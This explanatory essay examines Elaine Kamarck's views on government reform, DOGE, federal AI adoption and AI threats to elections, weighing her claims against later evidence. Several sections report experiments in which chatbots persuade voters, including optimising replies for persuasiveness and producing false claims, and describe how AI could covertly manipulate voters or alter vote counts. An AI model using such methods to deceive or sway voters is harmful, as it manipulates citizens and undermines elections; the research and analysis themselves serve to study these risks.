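# Elaine Kamarck on governing AI and AI in government

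## Kamarck's career and her views on technology in government

Elaine Kamarck is an American political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, where she founded the Center for Effective Public Management. She is best known for running the Clinton administration's programme to reform the federal government. According to Ballotpedia's *Elaine Kamarck*, she earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 1986, began working at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, in 1989, and was senior policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore from 1993 to 1997. She advised Gore again in the 2000 presidential campaign and taught public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School.

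She also has a long history in the Democratic Party, which is relevant to her views on elections because she knows campaigns from the inside, but only from the Democratic side. In 1989 she and William Galston wrote "The Politics of Evasion", a paper on the Democrats and the presidency. About 33 years later she discussed their sequel to it in an interview with the Niskanen Center, another think tank. For many years she was a member of the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body, and sat on the committee that writes its rules for choosing a presidential nominee.

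AI is a small part of her work, and most of what she has said about it concerns elections. Her first main statement is a 2018 Brookings essay on "malevolent soft power", her term for covert persuasion that aims to divide a society or discredit its elections. A podcast followed in 2023, after generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, had become available to the public. In 2024 she and Darrell West, a Brookings colleague, published *Lies that Kill*, a book about disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive. One modern form of disinformation is the deepfake, which is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. She has also discussed these themes in public talks.

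There is much less evidence of Kamarck's views on AI inside government agencies. In the 2018 essay, she calls many government uses of AI positive and gives emergency response as the example. Her views on technology in government are known mostly from the reform programme she ran in the 1990s, when the new technology was the internet, and from her criticism of the Trump administration's cuts thirty years later.

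### How the National Performance Review worked

Bill Clinton promised in the 1992 campaign to "reinvent government", a phrase he took from a bestseller by David Osborne and Ted Gaebler. In March 1993 he announced a six-month National Performance Review under Gore, and Kamarck ran it. In *Lessons for the Future of Government Reform*, Kamarck (2013) told a House committee that the central design choice was to recruit experienced civil servants as the reviewers, because career staff know better than anyone else what works and what doesn't.

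John Kamensky, Gore's deputy for the review, described how it worked in a Statecraft interview, *How to Build the '90s DOGE*. Earlier reformers had typically brought in outsiders, as Ronald Reagan did with business executives. The Clinton team planned for a staff of 35 to 50, but about 250 civil servants turned up. They split into about 24 teams for the major agencies and 14 for systems that cut across agencies, such as procurement and personnel. Kamensky had learned at the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that agencies often cannot fix themselves because others set the rules they must follow. He put the experts on each system in the same team as the people who had to use it, and they clashed a good deal. Each team reported weekly to a board of four. Gore held town halls with agency employees, took notes, and asked the teams to include the employees' stories in their draft.

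Gore had heard a similar story before the teams existed, when Bob Stone, a Defense Department official, came to the White House to tell him what was wrong with government. Military bases needed steam traps, valves that cost about $100 each, but the procurement office waited about a year to collect enough requests for a bulk order at $90 each. Meanwhile, a broken trap leaked about $50 worth of steam a week. The proposed remedy was to let base engineers buy small items with a credit card. Congress later passed a procurement reform that spread such cards across government, and Kamarck puts the savings in processing costs at about $250 million a year.

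The September 1993 report made some 380 major recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Performance Review and Other Government Reform Initiatives*. Clinton could carry out some of them by executive order, including one that told agencies to survey the people they served. Others needed legislation. Osborne wanted one big reinventing-government bill, but it failed, much as the civil servants had predicted, because such a broad bill must pass through many committees. The reformers then worked their changes into yearly spending and reauthorisation bills. Kamensky estimates that about 100 statutes included parts of the programme.

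Kamarck also credits the programme with bringing the internet into government. In 1997, when less than a quarter of the public was online, the programme published a plan for delivering information and benefits electronically. In 2000 the government opened firstgov.gov, a single portal that is now USA.gov.

In her testimony, Kamarck claimed 426,200 fewer federal jobs between January 1993 and September 2000, and $136 billion in savings. The jobs figure is more reliable than the savings figure, but the programme was not responsible for the whole reduction. Its initial target was 252,000 jobs, and Kamensky says agencies went beyond it partly because the Defense Department was shrinking after the Cold War. Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the estimate of $54.8 billion in savings from downsizing was reliable.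 He thought the rest of the claimed savings were reasonable but hard to prove, because nobody can know what the government would have spent without the reforms.

GAO's auditors were harsher. *NPR's Savings* (1999) examined how the White House budget office had estimated savings from six large recommendations at three agencies, about 22% of the total claim. For NASA, the office had credited the review with every expected reduction in the agency's budget from 1996 to 2000, $8.5 billion, although spending caps and NASA's own reforms were lowering that budget anyway. It had counted $770 million at the Agriculture Department twice. Its examiners could not document four of the six estimates. A further $23.1 billion of the overall claim was income from auctions of wireless licences, an idea that did not originate with the review. The auditors also found two claims too low, by about $1.9 billion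 together, and GAO warned against generalising from six cases. The audit means that the $136 billion is a sum of budget forecasts, but it doesn't show that the programme saved little. Kamarck was still presenting the figure to Congress as savings fourteen years later.

Another criticism concerns staffing rather than money, and it is more relevant to what Kamarck has said since. In *From Gore to DOGE*, Gabe Menchaca (2025) of the Niskanen Center argues that the number of jobs cut began as a measure of reform and became the target. By his account, Congress mandated the staff cuts faster than planned and did not simplify the rules that made the staff necessary, so agencies shed whoever was easiest to lose. Between 1992 and 2000, the number of procurement support staff fell by 59% and of human resources assistants by 43%, while the share of federal workers under 35 dropped from 26% to under 17%.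 Contractors filled the gaps, and by 2005 the combined workforce of employees, contractors and grantees was larger than in 1994. Kamensky largely concedes the point, telling Statecraft that "Congress ate dessert first." The Foundation for American Innovation's *To Defeat the Bureaucracy, Embrace Bureaucracy* (2025) is more sympathetic, presenting the layoffs as one part of a much broader effort to revitalise the civil service. That is a fair description of the intentions, but agencies still lost junior procurement staff.

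### The May 2025 argument

Kamarck made her fullest comparison between the 1990s and the present at a Brookings forum in May 2025, *The Future of Public Service* (2025). She was responding to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Donald Trump set up that January and Elon Musk first led. She said that the Clinton administration had cut the government too, and she did not object to cutting in itself. But her team had given notice, gone to Congress when a law had to change, and faced no lawsuits. DOGE issued firing notices before the Senate had confirmed the officials who would run the agencies, and the courts were reversing those notices one by one.

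She then argues that dismissing federal staff will do little about the growth in spending. Musk had promised to cut $2 trillion, more than a year's entire discretionary budget, which is the part of spending that Congress sets annually. Yet the federal workforce has stayed roughly constant since the 1960s, while the population and federal spending have grown, so staff numbers cannot explain the growth in spending. Her own cuts did reduce the workforce, but later hiring reversed them. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan who shared the panel with her, said that firing a quarter of all federal employees would save about 1% of federal spending.

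Kamarck credited technology and contracting with allowing the same number of people to run a much larger government. She took the finding that the workforce had stayed flat from the political scientist John DiIulio, whom she faulted for leaving out technology. When Clinton took office, the patent office had no website. Now people can do their business with government online, and she asked her audience to consider how much staff that saves. On contracting, she set aside purchases of goods, from F-35 fighters to soldiers' socks, because nobody wants the government to manufacture them. She said the other half or so of contracting deserves a close look, but warned that the numbers are very hard to pin down.

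Kamarck supported the technology half of this explanation with an example but no measurement. Menchaca's figures suggest that contracting was the bigger factor, since by 2023 there were nearly 2.1 contractors for every federal employee. But some of those figures support her point about technology. The average contracting specialist processed 622 contract actions in 1992 and 2,718 in 2024, and Menchaca allows that higher productivity may explain part of the rise. Kamensky remembers when small purchases required triplicate forms and weeks of waiting. Technology clearly replaced some labour, but it is unclear how much.

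Kamarck then argued that government still uses technology less efficiently than it could. In her view, every generation sees a big change in technology, and hers was the internet, which she barely knew of when she arrived at the White House in 1993. Some veterans of that period had hoped Musk would bring in a team of very smart people and take agencies into the next big change, but she said DOGE did "exactly the opposite". Moynihan gave the example of Direct File, a free online tax-filing tool that DOGE shut down, breaking up the team of government technologists behind it. He said they had built it in-house more cheaply than a vendor would have.

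Kamarck said DOGE was cutting "muscle, not fat". Her example was the Agriculture Department, which dismissed people working on avian flu just after a campaign in which Trump had emphasized the price of eggs, then scrambled to rehire them. It could not find some of them, and others had taken buyouts. She later tried to count such reversals. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025), which she updated in January 2026, records 25,747 cases in which the administration fired people and then took them back, including staff who look after the nuclear arsenal, whose dismissal lasted less than a day. Courts appear to have ordered around half of the rehirings, and a court can reinstate people because their dismissal was illegal, regardless of the value of their work. The cases that support her claim are the ones in which the agency acted without a court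 ruling or ahead of one, about a quarter of the total, which is still a lot of people.

But it is easier to tell which jobs were needed after they are gone. The clerks and junior buyers who left in the 1990s presumably seemed unnecessary at the time, yet according to Menchaca, their absence hurt the government for decades. Kamarck's contrast between her process and DOGE's is sound. Her claim to have cut the right things is weaker, and she did not address this criticism at the forum.

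Kamarck said the federal workforce is the most highly educated in the country, full of molecular biologists and nuclear physicists, but the government does not pay enough at the top. At the bottom, federal workers earn slightly more than others with a high-school education, and in the middle their pay is fairly competitive. But a molecular biologist can earn far more at a drug company than at the National Institutes of Health. She called this "a bitch of a political problem" because a member of Congress would have to tell voters whose families live on about $85,000 a year that the government needs to hire scientists at $280,000 to $300,000.

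The panel's only real disagreement was over whether the damage would last. Kamarck thought all of it was reversible because it rested on executive orders, which the next president can undo. Moynihan answered that breaking things is easier than building them. When someone who has spent five or ten years becoming an expert leaves, the person who fills the post four years later lacks that knowledge, and many of those who left may not want to return to an employer that no longer offers the security it once did. His argument seems stronger, because undoing an order may not undo its effects on people, and Kamarck partly agreed with him. Minutes later she said that the insults to civil servants might be the most lasting damage, since they would put young people off government work, and she advised young people who wanted such a career to wait a couple of years.

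Kamarck said nothing about AI on that panel. Moynihan briefly said that he expected DOGE to try building AI tools, and that it would count against DOGE if they worked badly. On a second panel, Dan Chenok of the IBM Center for the Business of Government argued that AI could improve services and help detect fraud, and Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service said that bringing in technologists achieves little if senior officials do not understand what AI is for. Kamarck comes a little closer to the subject in her study of the firings and rehirings, where she grants that agencies may "replace manpower with better technology" but does not say which technology.

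### Federal AI adoption as a test of her view

Her general argument can still be compared with how agencies are using AI. For Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter examined agencies' inventories of their AI uses and interviewed current and former federal technologists. Forty-one agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, up 69% from 2024 and five times the 2023 total. GAO counted 32 generative AI uses at eleven agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Reimagining Government Part 4*.

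These figures count inventory entries that agencies report themselves. Some offices are unsure what belongs in the inventory, and Wirtschafter thinks clearer instructions explain part of the increase. Of the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% are still pilots or not yet in service. Five large agencies account for more than half of all entries. The average large agency reported 211 uses, while the average small agency reported five. This largely supports Kamarck's complaint that government uses technology less well than it could, though a few big departments are moving quickly.

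The same data complicate her treatment of technology and contracting as separate reasons why the workforce stayed flat. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed AI systems for which the agencies' inventories give details. Agencies often acquire technology by contracting for it, and then need their own staff who can judge what the vendor has delivered. Such people are scarce. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since 2016 explicitly mention AI. Wirtschafter lists low salaries among the obstacles, as Kamarck would expect, but also slow hiring, poor promotion prospects and an application process that favours insiders, none of which would change with higher pay at the top.

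Wirtschafter's evidence on DOGE is the closest to a direct test of the May 2025 argument. In Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), she describes three ways DOGE may have slowed agencies down. Probationary staff were the easiest to remove in the mass firings, and they included many of the AI specialists the Biden administration had just recruited. Employees who heard AI described as a way to shrink the workforce had reason to delay its adoption. DOGE also had access to sensitive records, though several courts found it could not show a legitimate need for that access. This made officials warier of sharing data at all, much as Moynihan had predicted at the forum.

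Kamarck is right to say only that DOGE "may" have slowed the adoption of AI, because reported uses rose by 69% in the year DOGE was most active. The inventories cannot show whether uses would have risen faster without DOGE, and they leave out any AI that DOGE deployed itself. Her case is better supported on the loss of specialists. Job listings that ask for AI skills rose from none in 2016 to 318 in 2024, but since the start of 2025 the government has posted only 160 for full-time roles.

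## Malevolent soft power: the 2018 argument about AI and elections

In *Malevolent soft power, AI, and the threat to democracy* (Brookings, 2018), Kamarck argues that Russia used a new kind of power on American voters in 2016, that this probably led some Black voters not to vote, and that AI will give the next attacker far better tools. The essay came out four years before ChatGPT, and there is now evidence on most of its forecasts.

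### Whether deception is soft power

Joseph Nye, Kamarck's colleague and former dean at Harvard, coined the term "soft power". She quotes his 2004 definition, "getting others to want the outcomes that you want", and contrasts it with hard power, of which military force is the main example. She classes Russia's actions in 2016 as soft power because its operatives forced nobody and instead made voters want to stay home or back a third party. She calls this malevolent because of its purpose.

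In her essay, Kamarck stresses that foreign interest in American elections is old. In 1800 France preferred Thomas Jefferson's party and Britain preferred John Adams's. Russia's preference for Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton was ordinary in that sense, since it wanted sanctions lifted and NATO weakened. The new element, in her view, is the attempt to make citizens doubt elections themselves and to widen existing divisions, especially over race.

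The distinction is useful, but many of the 2016 messages fall on both sides of it. Telling Black voters that voting is pointless, for example, discredits the election and also helps Trump. Events after the vote are better evidence for her argument. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company with close ties to the Kremlin, ran the fake accounts. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), the IRA's activity rose after election day, by 238% on Instagram. That November it organised one rally in New York for the president-elect and another against him, and it had no reason to organise the second if it only wanted Trump in office.

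The word "soft" is harder to defend, because Nye put the same events in another category. Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig of the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democratic groups abroad, had coined the term "sharp power" for information warfare by authoritarian states. Nye, in *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, defines it as the deceptive use of information for hostile purposes and calls it a type of hard power. His test is whether the target chooses freely. A robber with a gun doesn't care what the victim thinks, but someone who persuades a person to give up a wallet depends on it. Nye argues that deception is hard power, like the gun, because it limits what the victim can freely choose. By this test, the Russian channel RT uses soft power when it broadcasts openly abroad, even if the message is unwelcome, but China uses sharp power when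 it secretly backs foreign radio stations, as the CIA did when it secretly funded parties in Italy's 1948 election. One of Nye's examples is "Pizzagate", a false rumour about child abuse in a Washington restaurant. Kamarck lists a version of it among the messages aimed at supporters of Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination.

By that test, "Blacktivist", an account run by Russians posing as Black Americans, is sharp power. It also differs from soft power in what attracted its followers. Nye writes in *Countering the Authoritarian Challenge* that a country's soft power rests mainly on its culture, political values and foreign policies. Blacktivist's followers were not attracted to anything about Russia, and most would presumably have left if they had known who was writing.

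Kamarck could fairly reply that nobody coerced these people, and that treating deception as coercion stretches the idea of hard power. Nye concedes that the line is hard to see, since all persuasion involves choices about framing. He also accepts that soft power can serve evil ends, and says Osama bin Laden attracted the September 11 hijackers with ideas, without threats or payment. So malevolent soft power can exist, and Walker's *The Authoritarian Threat* had earlier suggested something similar, a "malign mirror image" of soft power. But the Russian accounts are a poor example because they depended on concealment. By the same distinction, a chatbot uses soft power in Nye's sense if it openly argues for a candidate, but not if it poses as a neighbour.

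### The votes Clinton lost in 2016

Kamarck's account of the Russian messages relies mostly on the February 2018 indictment of the IRA by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated the interference. Blacktivist bought Instagram advertisements assuring readers that a vote for Jill Stein, the Green candidate, was not wasted. Another account, "Woke Blacks", told readers they would be better off not voting at all. IRA staff had instructions to criticise Clinton and the other candidates, except Sanders and Trump.

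Her evidence on Sanders supporters is more mixed. Volunteers who ran their Facebook groups noticed strangers posting anti-Clinton links. One volunteer in San Diego traced 40% of the senders to Macedonia and Albania. Another thought that members who linked to only one site were there to push advertising. Some of these links may have come from people who wanted money, so they are weaker evidence of a Russian operation than the indictment is.

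In the Brookings essay, Kamarck then compares Barack Obama's 2012 vote with Clinton's 2016 vote in three counties with large Black populations, each in a state that Clinton narrowly lost.

| County | Obama 2012 | Clinton 2016 | Fall | Trump's margin in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne (Michigan) | 595,846 | 519,444 | 76,402 (12.8%) | 10,704 |
| Milwaukee (Wisconsin) | 332,438 | 288,822 | 43,616 (13.1%) | 22,748 |
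| Philadelphia (Pennsylvania) | 588,806 | 584,025 | 4,781 (0.8%) | 44,292 |

The drop from Obama's vote to Clinton's in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, was seven times Trump's margin in Michigan. If Clinton had matched Obama there and nothing else had changed, she would have won the state by about 65,700 votes. Matching him in Milwaukee would have won her Wisconsin. But she also needed Pennsylvania to become president, and the drop in Philadelphia was only about a ninth of Trump's margin in that state.

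These losses were large enough to matter in two states, but their size does not show what caused them. County totals include voters of every race, and someone who voted for Obama but not for Clinton may have switched to Trump, chosen a third party, stayed at home or moved away. Kamarck narrows this down using Black turnout, which she says fell by 12.4% in Michigan, 12.3% in Wisconsin and 2.1% in Pennsylvania. She grants that there were many causes and that Clinton was neither Black nor as charismatic as Obama. But Black turnout had risen in 2000 and 2004, when the Democrats ran two uncharismatic white men, and she thinks the racism of Trump's campaign should have brought Black voters out. She concludes that Russian interference "thus becomes a likely suspect".

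This is an argument by elimination, but Kamarck rules out few alternatives. She mentions stricter identification rules, cuts to early voting, the FBI director's announcement about Clinton's emails eleven days before the vote, and a Clinton campaign with too few people on the ground in Wayne County. Philadelphia also weakens her case, because Facebook and Instagram reached Black voters there as easily as in Detroit, yet the Democratic vote hardly changed. Local causes would explain the difference more simply than a national influence campaign, unless the IRA targeted Michigan and Wisconsin much more heavily. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 32 advertisements targeted at Michigan before the election and 55 at Wisconsin, overwhelmingly about police brutality.

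The Committee does confirm Kamarck's account of whom the IRA targeted, finding that operatives targeted no group more than African-Americans. Over 66% of the Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and the Blacktivist page drew 11.2 million engagements. The Committee also cites research that found messages discouraging likely Clinton voters from voting, but no comparable effort against the right. Only about 5% of the advertisements seen before the election named Clinton or Trump, but that figure understates the political intent because operatives typically built trust with harmless posts before slipping in a political one. A page called "Army of Jesus" posted devotional messages for days before claiming that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance.

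The Senate evidence counts against one suggestion in Kamarck's essay, that the Russians may have used data stolen from Clinton's pollster to find voters who were tempted by a third party. On Facebook, at least, the IRA never used the tool that lets advertisers upload a list of people to reach. The Committee's eight findings include no estimate of how many votes the operation changed.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring that in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They repeatedly surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts of every account these users followed. They then counted the Russian posts that could have appeared in each user's feed and compared that number with any change between the user's preference in April and their vote in November. One of their measures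 also counted a switch to a third party or to not voting, the behaviour that concerns Kamarck.

They found no meaningful relationship on any of these measures. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The best estimate of the effect on Trump's vote was a drop of 0.18 percentage points, and in 95% of simulations any gain for Trump was below 0.7 points.

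The study compares that limit with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, which it calls his closest win. But Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points, so the result can't rule out an effect large enough to decide that state. The study is also observational, uses a national sample from one platform, and could record only what appeared in people's feeds, not what they read. It leaves out Instagram, where the IRA drew more than twice as many engagements as on Facebook, and the emails that Russian intelligence stole from the Democrats and released. A small effect on Black voters in Detroit therefore remains possible, but Kamarck has no direct evidence of one.

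Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. This effect fits Kamarck's concept of an attack on trust better than her own argument about turnout does. It also means people who overstate Russia's success in 2016 may be helping Russia.

### Machines that argue with voters

Kamarck writes that in 2016 a campaign had to find a wavering voter, then send a message such as "Don't waste your vote." She expected AI to do both in a single phone call, detecting the voter's concern and answering it at once. A hostile caller could instead magnify the concern. She called this "high-frequency trading in political persuasion". The AI would also learn as it went, so if voters doubted one smear about Clinton, it would try another and keep whichever worked.

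Chatbots can now hold such conversations. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. So Kamarck was right that a machine that answers back would persuade better than a fixed message.

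She seems to have been less right about why. In her scenario, the advantage comes from knowing the individual voter's concern. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Simply instructing the models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect much more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. The experiment shows that a profile of the voter adds little, but not that listening is useless, because the models still responded to what people told them.

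Her forecast about learning was more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot choose the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This increased the persuasive effect of two freely available models by 2.32 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9 and matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive system and avoid the large companies' safeguards. The gain for leading commercial models was smaller, about 0.6 points. The system also learned between rounds of the experiment, using finished conversations, whereas Kamarck imagined a machine that adapts during the campaign.

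Most of the messages in Kamarck's examples are lies, but lying gave the chatbots no clear advantage. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Chatbots also made false claims without being told to. Under the most persuasive combination of settings, nearly 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. In a commentary on the companion study in *Nature*, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that inaccuracies can spread even when a model is instructed to stay truthful. A campaign could therefore mislead voters with a chatbot without the malevolence in Kamarck's definition.

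In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. In the three election experiments, people talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to the abstract, these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do.

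That comparison relied on the findings of earlier advertising studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both conditions within one experiment. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the 5.9 comes from an earlier study because a technical fault had blanked out the video. The typical participant wrote 68 words and received 614, so the exchanges look more like lectures than attempts to draw out a voter's worries. Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to use information cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7,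 so the best method seems to depend on the model.

All these people had agreed to take part in a study, and many were paid. In the *Nature* experiments they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results are evidence about open persuasion rather than the covert kind that Kamarck feared. Participants in the British experiment could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so some people are willing to talk politics with a machine. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well persuade better. But a campaign's harder problem is keeping the voter in the conversation, since someone who gets an unexpected call during dinner can hang up.

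### Forged words and altered counts

Kamarck also predicted in the 2018 essay that AI would be used to show candidates saying things they never said. At the time, software could reshape a speaker's lips to match an audio clip if it had plenty of video of that person. This made world leaders the easiest targets, but Kamarck noted that even small campaigns film their opponents' appearances. She thought that whoever released a damaging forgery 48 hours before the vote would probably gain from it, though she was unsure whether later forgeries would work as well. Her precedents, the November 2000 news of George W. Bush's old drunk-driving arrest and the 2016 FBI announcement, were both true stories. They suggest that late news can move voters, but a forgery also has to remain believable after it is denied. The deepfakes that have appeared in elections since 2023 are better evidence of whether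 forgeries can do that.

Kamarck's last forecast is that AI could break into a state's counting system and change the totals. Politicians know roughly how each precinct votes, so crude fraud stands out, such as a precinct reporting more votes than it has residents. An AI could make many small changes that fit the usual pattern, which she thought would be "nearly impossible to detect".

That is true if officials look only at totals. Kamarck does not mention paper ballots, which give officials a second record that no intruder can alter through a computer. In a post-election audit, officials draw ballots at random and compare them with what the machines recorded. The audit doesn't rely on past voting patterns, so it can detect false totals however natural they look.

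Kamarck's Michigan figures show how well a ballot audit can work. To reverse the 2016 result there by switching votes between the two candidates, an attacker would have had to overcome a margin of 10,704. Each switch changes the margin by two, so this would have taken at least 5,353 switches, or about one in every 850 of the 4.55 million votes for Clinton and Trump. If auditors check n of those ballots at random, the chance that they miss every switched vote is about (1 − 1/850)ⁿ. Checking about 2,550 ballots would therefore give them a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. A risk-limiting audit builds on this idea by having officials keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. An attacker could make detection less likely by switching fewer votes, but fewer than 5,353 switches would not change the winner.

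The calculation assumes that officials can match each paper ballot to its electronic record. Many places can compare only whole batches, which takes more work, and some states' audits are too weak to catch a small change. The paper must also be secure and show what the voter chose. In 2016 most Pennsylvania voters used machines that left no paper record, so Kamarck's warning applied there in full. Pennsylvania and nearly all of the country have since moved to paper. In 2020 Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand. The count confirmed Joe Biden's narrow win and found several thousand ballots that a few counties had missed.

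AI may make it easier to break into election systems, but a good audit works equally well however skilled the intruder is. An audit does not protect the voter rolls, which Kamarck also names as a target. If an intruder deletes a voter's name, that voter may never cast a ballot to audit.

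## Disinformation as a business, and deepfakes in elections

People may doubt an election result even after an audit confirms the count. Kamarck and West (2024), in *Lies that Kill*, trace the spread of false stories to four causes that work together: political polarisation, cheap digital tools, organised networks and profit. Polarised people are ready to believe the worst of the other side, and cheap tools let almost anyone produce false stories. Networks carry these stories to a large audience, and the income gives them a reason to continue. Kamarck and West apply this account to elections, climate change, public health, race and war.

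At the book's launch in September 2024, West presented most of the theory and Kamarck most of the advice. Readers can tell their views apart in the transcript, Brookings' *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation* (2024), but it is uncorrected and gets some dates wrong. West said the book was distinctive for its discussion of profits and networks.

### How false stories make money

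West said that websites can earn money from false stories by charging subscriptions, carrying advertisements and selling merchandise such as T-shirts and hats to people who like to display their beliefs. He gave the Ku Klux Klan as a historical example. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt obtained its accounts and found that it raised $25 million in 1924, more than $300 million in today's money. Members paid $10 to join, $5 a year in dues and $6.50 for a robe and hood, which the Klan forbade them to make themselves.

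Kamarck's example was Alex Jones, founder of the Infowars website and broadcasts. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Jones told his audience that the victims were actors and that Democrats had staged the shooting to win support for gun control. Victims' parents sued him, and Kamarck stressed that such lawsuits are valuable because they force defendants to hand over their records. The University of Maryland School of Public Policy's *Disinformation in the Digital Age* describes a later talk in which she said he "made millions off of subscriptions, products and speeches." The products mattered most, because Jones's free broadcasts attracted people who distrusted doctors and officials, and his online shop sold them dietary supplements and survival gear. According to records from the lawsuits, the shop's sales were about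 $165 million between 2015 and 2018.

Those sales came from the whole Infowars business, so they don't show how much the Sandy Hook lie earned. Kamarck also said that Jones was relatively obscure before the shooting, but Jones had already spent a decade spreading conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks to a national audience. The case shows that an audience willing to believe such stories is worth a lot of money, but it is weaker evidence that any particular lie is profitable.

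Pizzagate shows how a rumour spreads. Russian intelligence stole the emails of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in October 2016, not that summer as West said. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, noticed frequent mentions of "cheese pizza" and decided that the initials stood for child pornography. They decided that the supposed crimes took place at Comet Ping Pong, a Washington pizzeria. Larger sites and broadcasters, including Jones, then repeated the story. That December, Edgar Maddison Welch drove from North Carolina with an assault rifle and a handgun to rescue the children he believed were held there. He found no children, and the pizzeria had no basement.

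Kamarck told the launch audience that she laughed when she first heard about Pizzagate. She now thinks that rumours that take hold usually have organised networks behind them. That describes the later stages of Pizzagate well, but the 4chan users apparently had nothing to sell. The 2024 rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets also began by accident. According to West, reporters traced it to a woman who had made an almost random comment and was now embarrassed by it. Far-right websites picked it up, it reached a presidential debate, and dozens of bomb threats followed. In both cases the networks picked up an existing rumour that suited them. Not all such networks are on the right. West described yoga websites that shared the anti-vaccine movement's suspicion of drug companies and sold herbal remedies, some of which led to action by federal regulators.

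At the Brookings launch, West said that generative AI lowers the cost of producing false material and removes the need for technical skill, because the tools now work from a written request or a template. Kamarck said much the same in Maryland, where she called current deepfakes cheap and "realistic enough to fool millions." Yet Pizzagate spread without generative AI, and in Springfield the AI-made pictures illustrated a rumour that was already spreading online. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes how images and memes of animal abuse flooded the internet.

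### The bamboo ballots

Kamarck advises citizens who see something outrageous, even about a politician they dislike, to stop and ask whether it could be true. If they doubt it, she says, they should not forward it, because forwarding is how a rumour reaches the mainstream press.

One of her favourite examples is a story from Arizona after the 2020 election, which the transcript misdates to 2000. In the story, someone printed 40,000 ballots in China, marked them for Joe Biden and sent them to Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes, so 40,000 forged ballots could have decided the result. In 2021 a contractor working for Republicans in the state senate reviewed the county's 2.1 million ballots, and some of its workers checked the paper for bamboo fibres.

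Kamarck asked whether all Chinese paper contains bamboo, and why a forger would not have used another kind. A ballot lists many local offices, so the forgers would have needed the right candidates for each one, with every name spelled correctly. Officials record who holds the ballots at every stage and both parties have people in the room, so someone would have had to bring 40,000 extra ballots past Republican observers, who in her words are "generally not asleep at the wheel." Officials also compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, which she did not mention. The contractor's own count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer.

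Common sense is enough to answer the question about paper, but the others require knowing how elections work. Kamarck acknowledges this by asking for common sense "along with an understanding of the underlying processes." She praised Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, for arranging tours of voting centres and showing the count on video around the clock. That may help people who are unsure, but it will do less for those who already think the officials are taking part in the fraud.

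### When the fake is plausible

Kamarck's examples are easy to dismiss because each would require many people to keep an enormous secret. A forged recording of a candidate insulting voters is harder to dismiss, because it requires no conspiracy and candidates do say such things. West described a video in which a woman in a wheelchair said that Kamala Harris had left her paralysed in a hit-and-run accident 13 years earlier. Researchers concluded that Russia had engineered the video, but its story was plausible and millions of people had watched it.

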